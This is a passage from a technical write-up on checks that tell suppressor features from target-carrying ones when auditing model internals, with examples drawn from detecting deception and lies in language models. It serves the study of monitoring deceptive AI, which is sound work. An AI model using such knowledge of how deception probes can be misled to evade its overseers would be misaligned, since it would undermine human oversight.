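**Gain when added.** Next, the auditor trains the model with and without the feature and compares the two versions on new data. The main evidence for a suppressor is a repeatable gain from a feature that has no association with the target by itself. The coherence score in *Alignment Forecasting* fails both parts of this test because it predicts misbehaviour by itself and doesn't improve predictions on new data when added.

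A feature's pattern value is its covariance with the model's output. A value of zero suggests that the model has cancelled the feature's noise completely. If the feature is unrelated to the target but the value isn't zero, the cancellation may be incomplete, perhaps because of a penalty on large weights. The pattern value can also mislead if the auditor computes it on data whose noise differs from the noise in the training data.

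**Signed contributions by class.** In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. In the running example, x1 contributes an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while x2 averages zero in both. Individual contributions from x2 are still sizeable, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Within each class, they correlate negatively with those of x1, which shows that x2 cancels noise in x1. Taking absolute values before averaging would hide both the difference between classes and the negative correlation.

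**Matched and random interventions.** If swapping a feature's value between inputs that differ only in the target has no effect on the output, but swapping it between random inputs does, the feature affects the output without carrying the target. Closely matched inputs are hard to find for language models. Even the identical denials in Al Zami and colleagues' comparison followed different questions. They used 1,000 random directions as a reference for detection. The same reference would be useful for interventions, since a swap along an arbitrary direction may also change the output.

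Finally, the auditor collects or constructs data where the suspected noise no longer affects both features together, for example by changing the mix of topics. If the feature remains unrelated to the target but its benefit disappears or turns into harm, it was probably cancelling noise. This check also measures the practical risk.

A confounder can look just like a target-carrying feature in the first four checks, so the auditor has to make a different change, breaking the confounder's link with the class while leaving the rest of the data alone. In *Feature salience*, the score of networks trained on class-linked watermarks fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes, but only to 0.86 on pictures with no watermark. Removing the watermark revealed less of the networks' dependence on it than making it uninformative did.

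### Cases that remain ambiguous

A feature that passes the first two checks for a suppressor may instead carry half of a joint signal. Testing pairs of features can sometimes distinguish the two cases. In the three-feature example from Gjølbye and colleagues, p = s1 + d, q = s2 − d and r = d, and the target depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. No feature predicts the target alone. The only pair that does is p and q, because pairing r with either one reveals just s1 or just s2. This identifies r as the suppressor. Testing pairs doesn't help with the earlier encrypted message, where the data are identical whether a feature is the key or a genuine half of the signal.

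Many real features will also fall between the categories. Martin and Haufe use a broader definition, under which a suppressor may be informative as long as a path with a collider connects it to the target. For example, a conversation's topic could be weakly associated with deception and also help remove noise from another activation. No single label is correct for such a feature, but the checks can still estimate how much it predicts alone and how much it adds when combined with others.

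The labels can also cause errors. If most of the lies in a dataset concern one topic, a feature for that topic will predict them and look like a deception feature. The same feature may be a pure suppressor in a more balanced dataset. An auditor can't discover this by repeating the checks on more data with the same imbalance.
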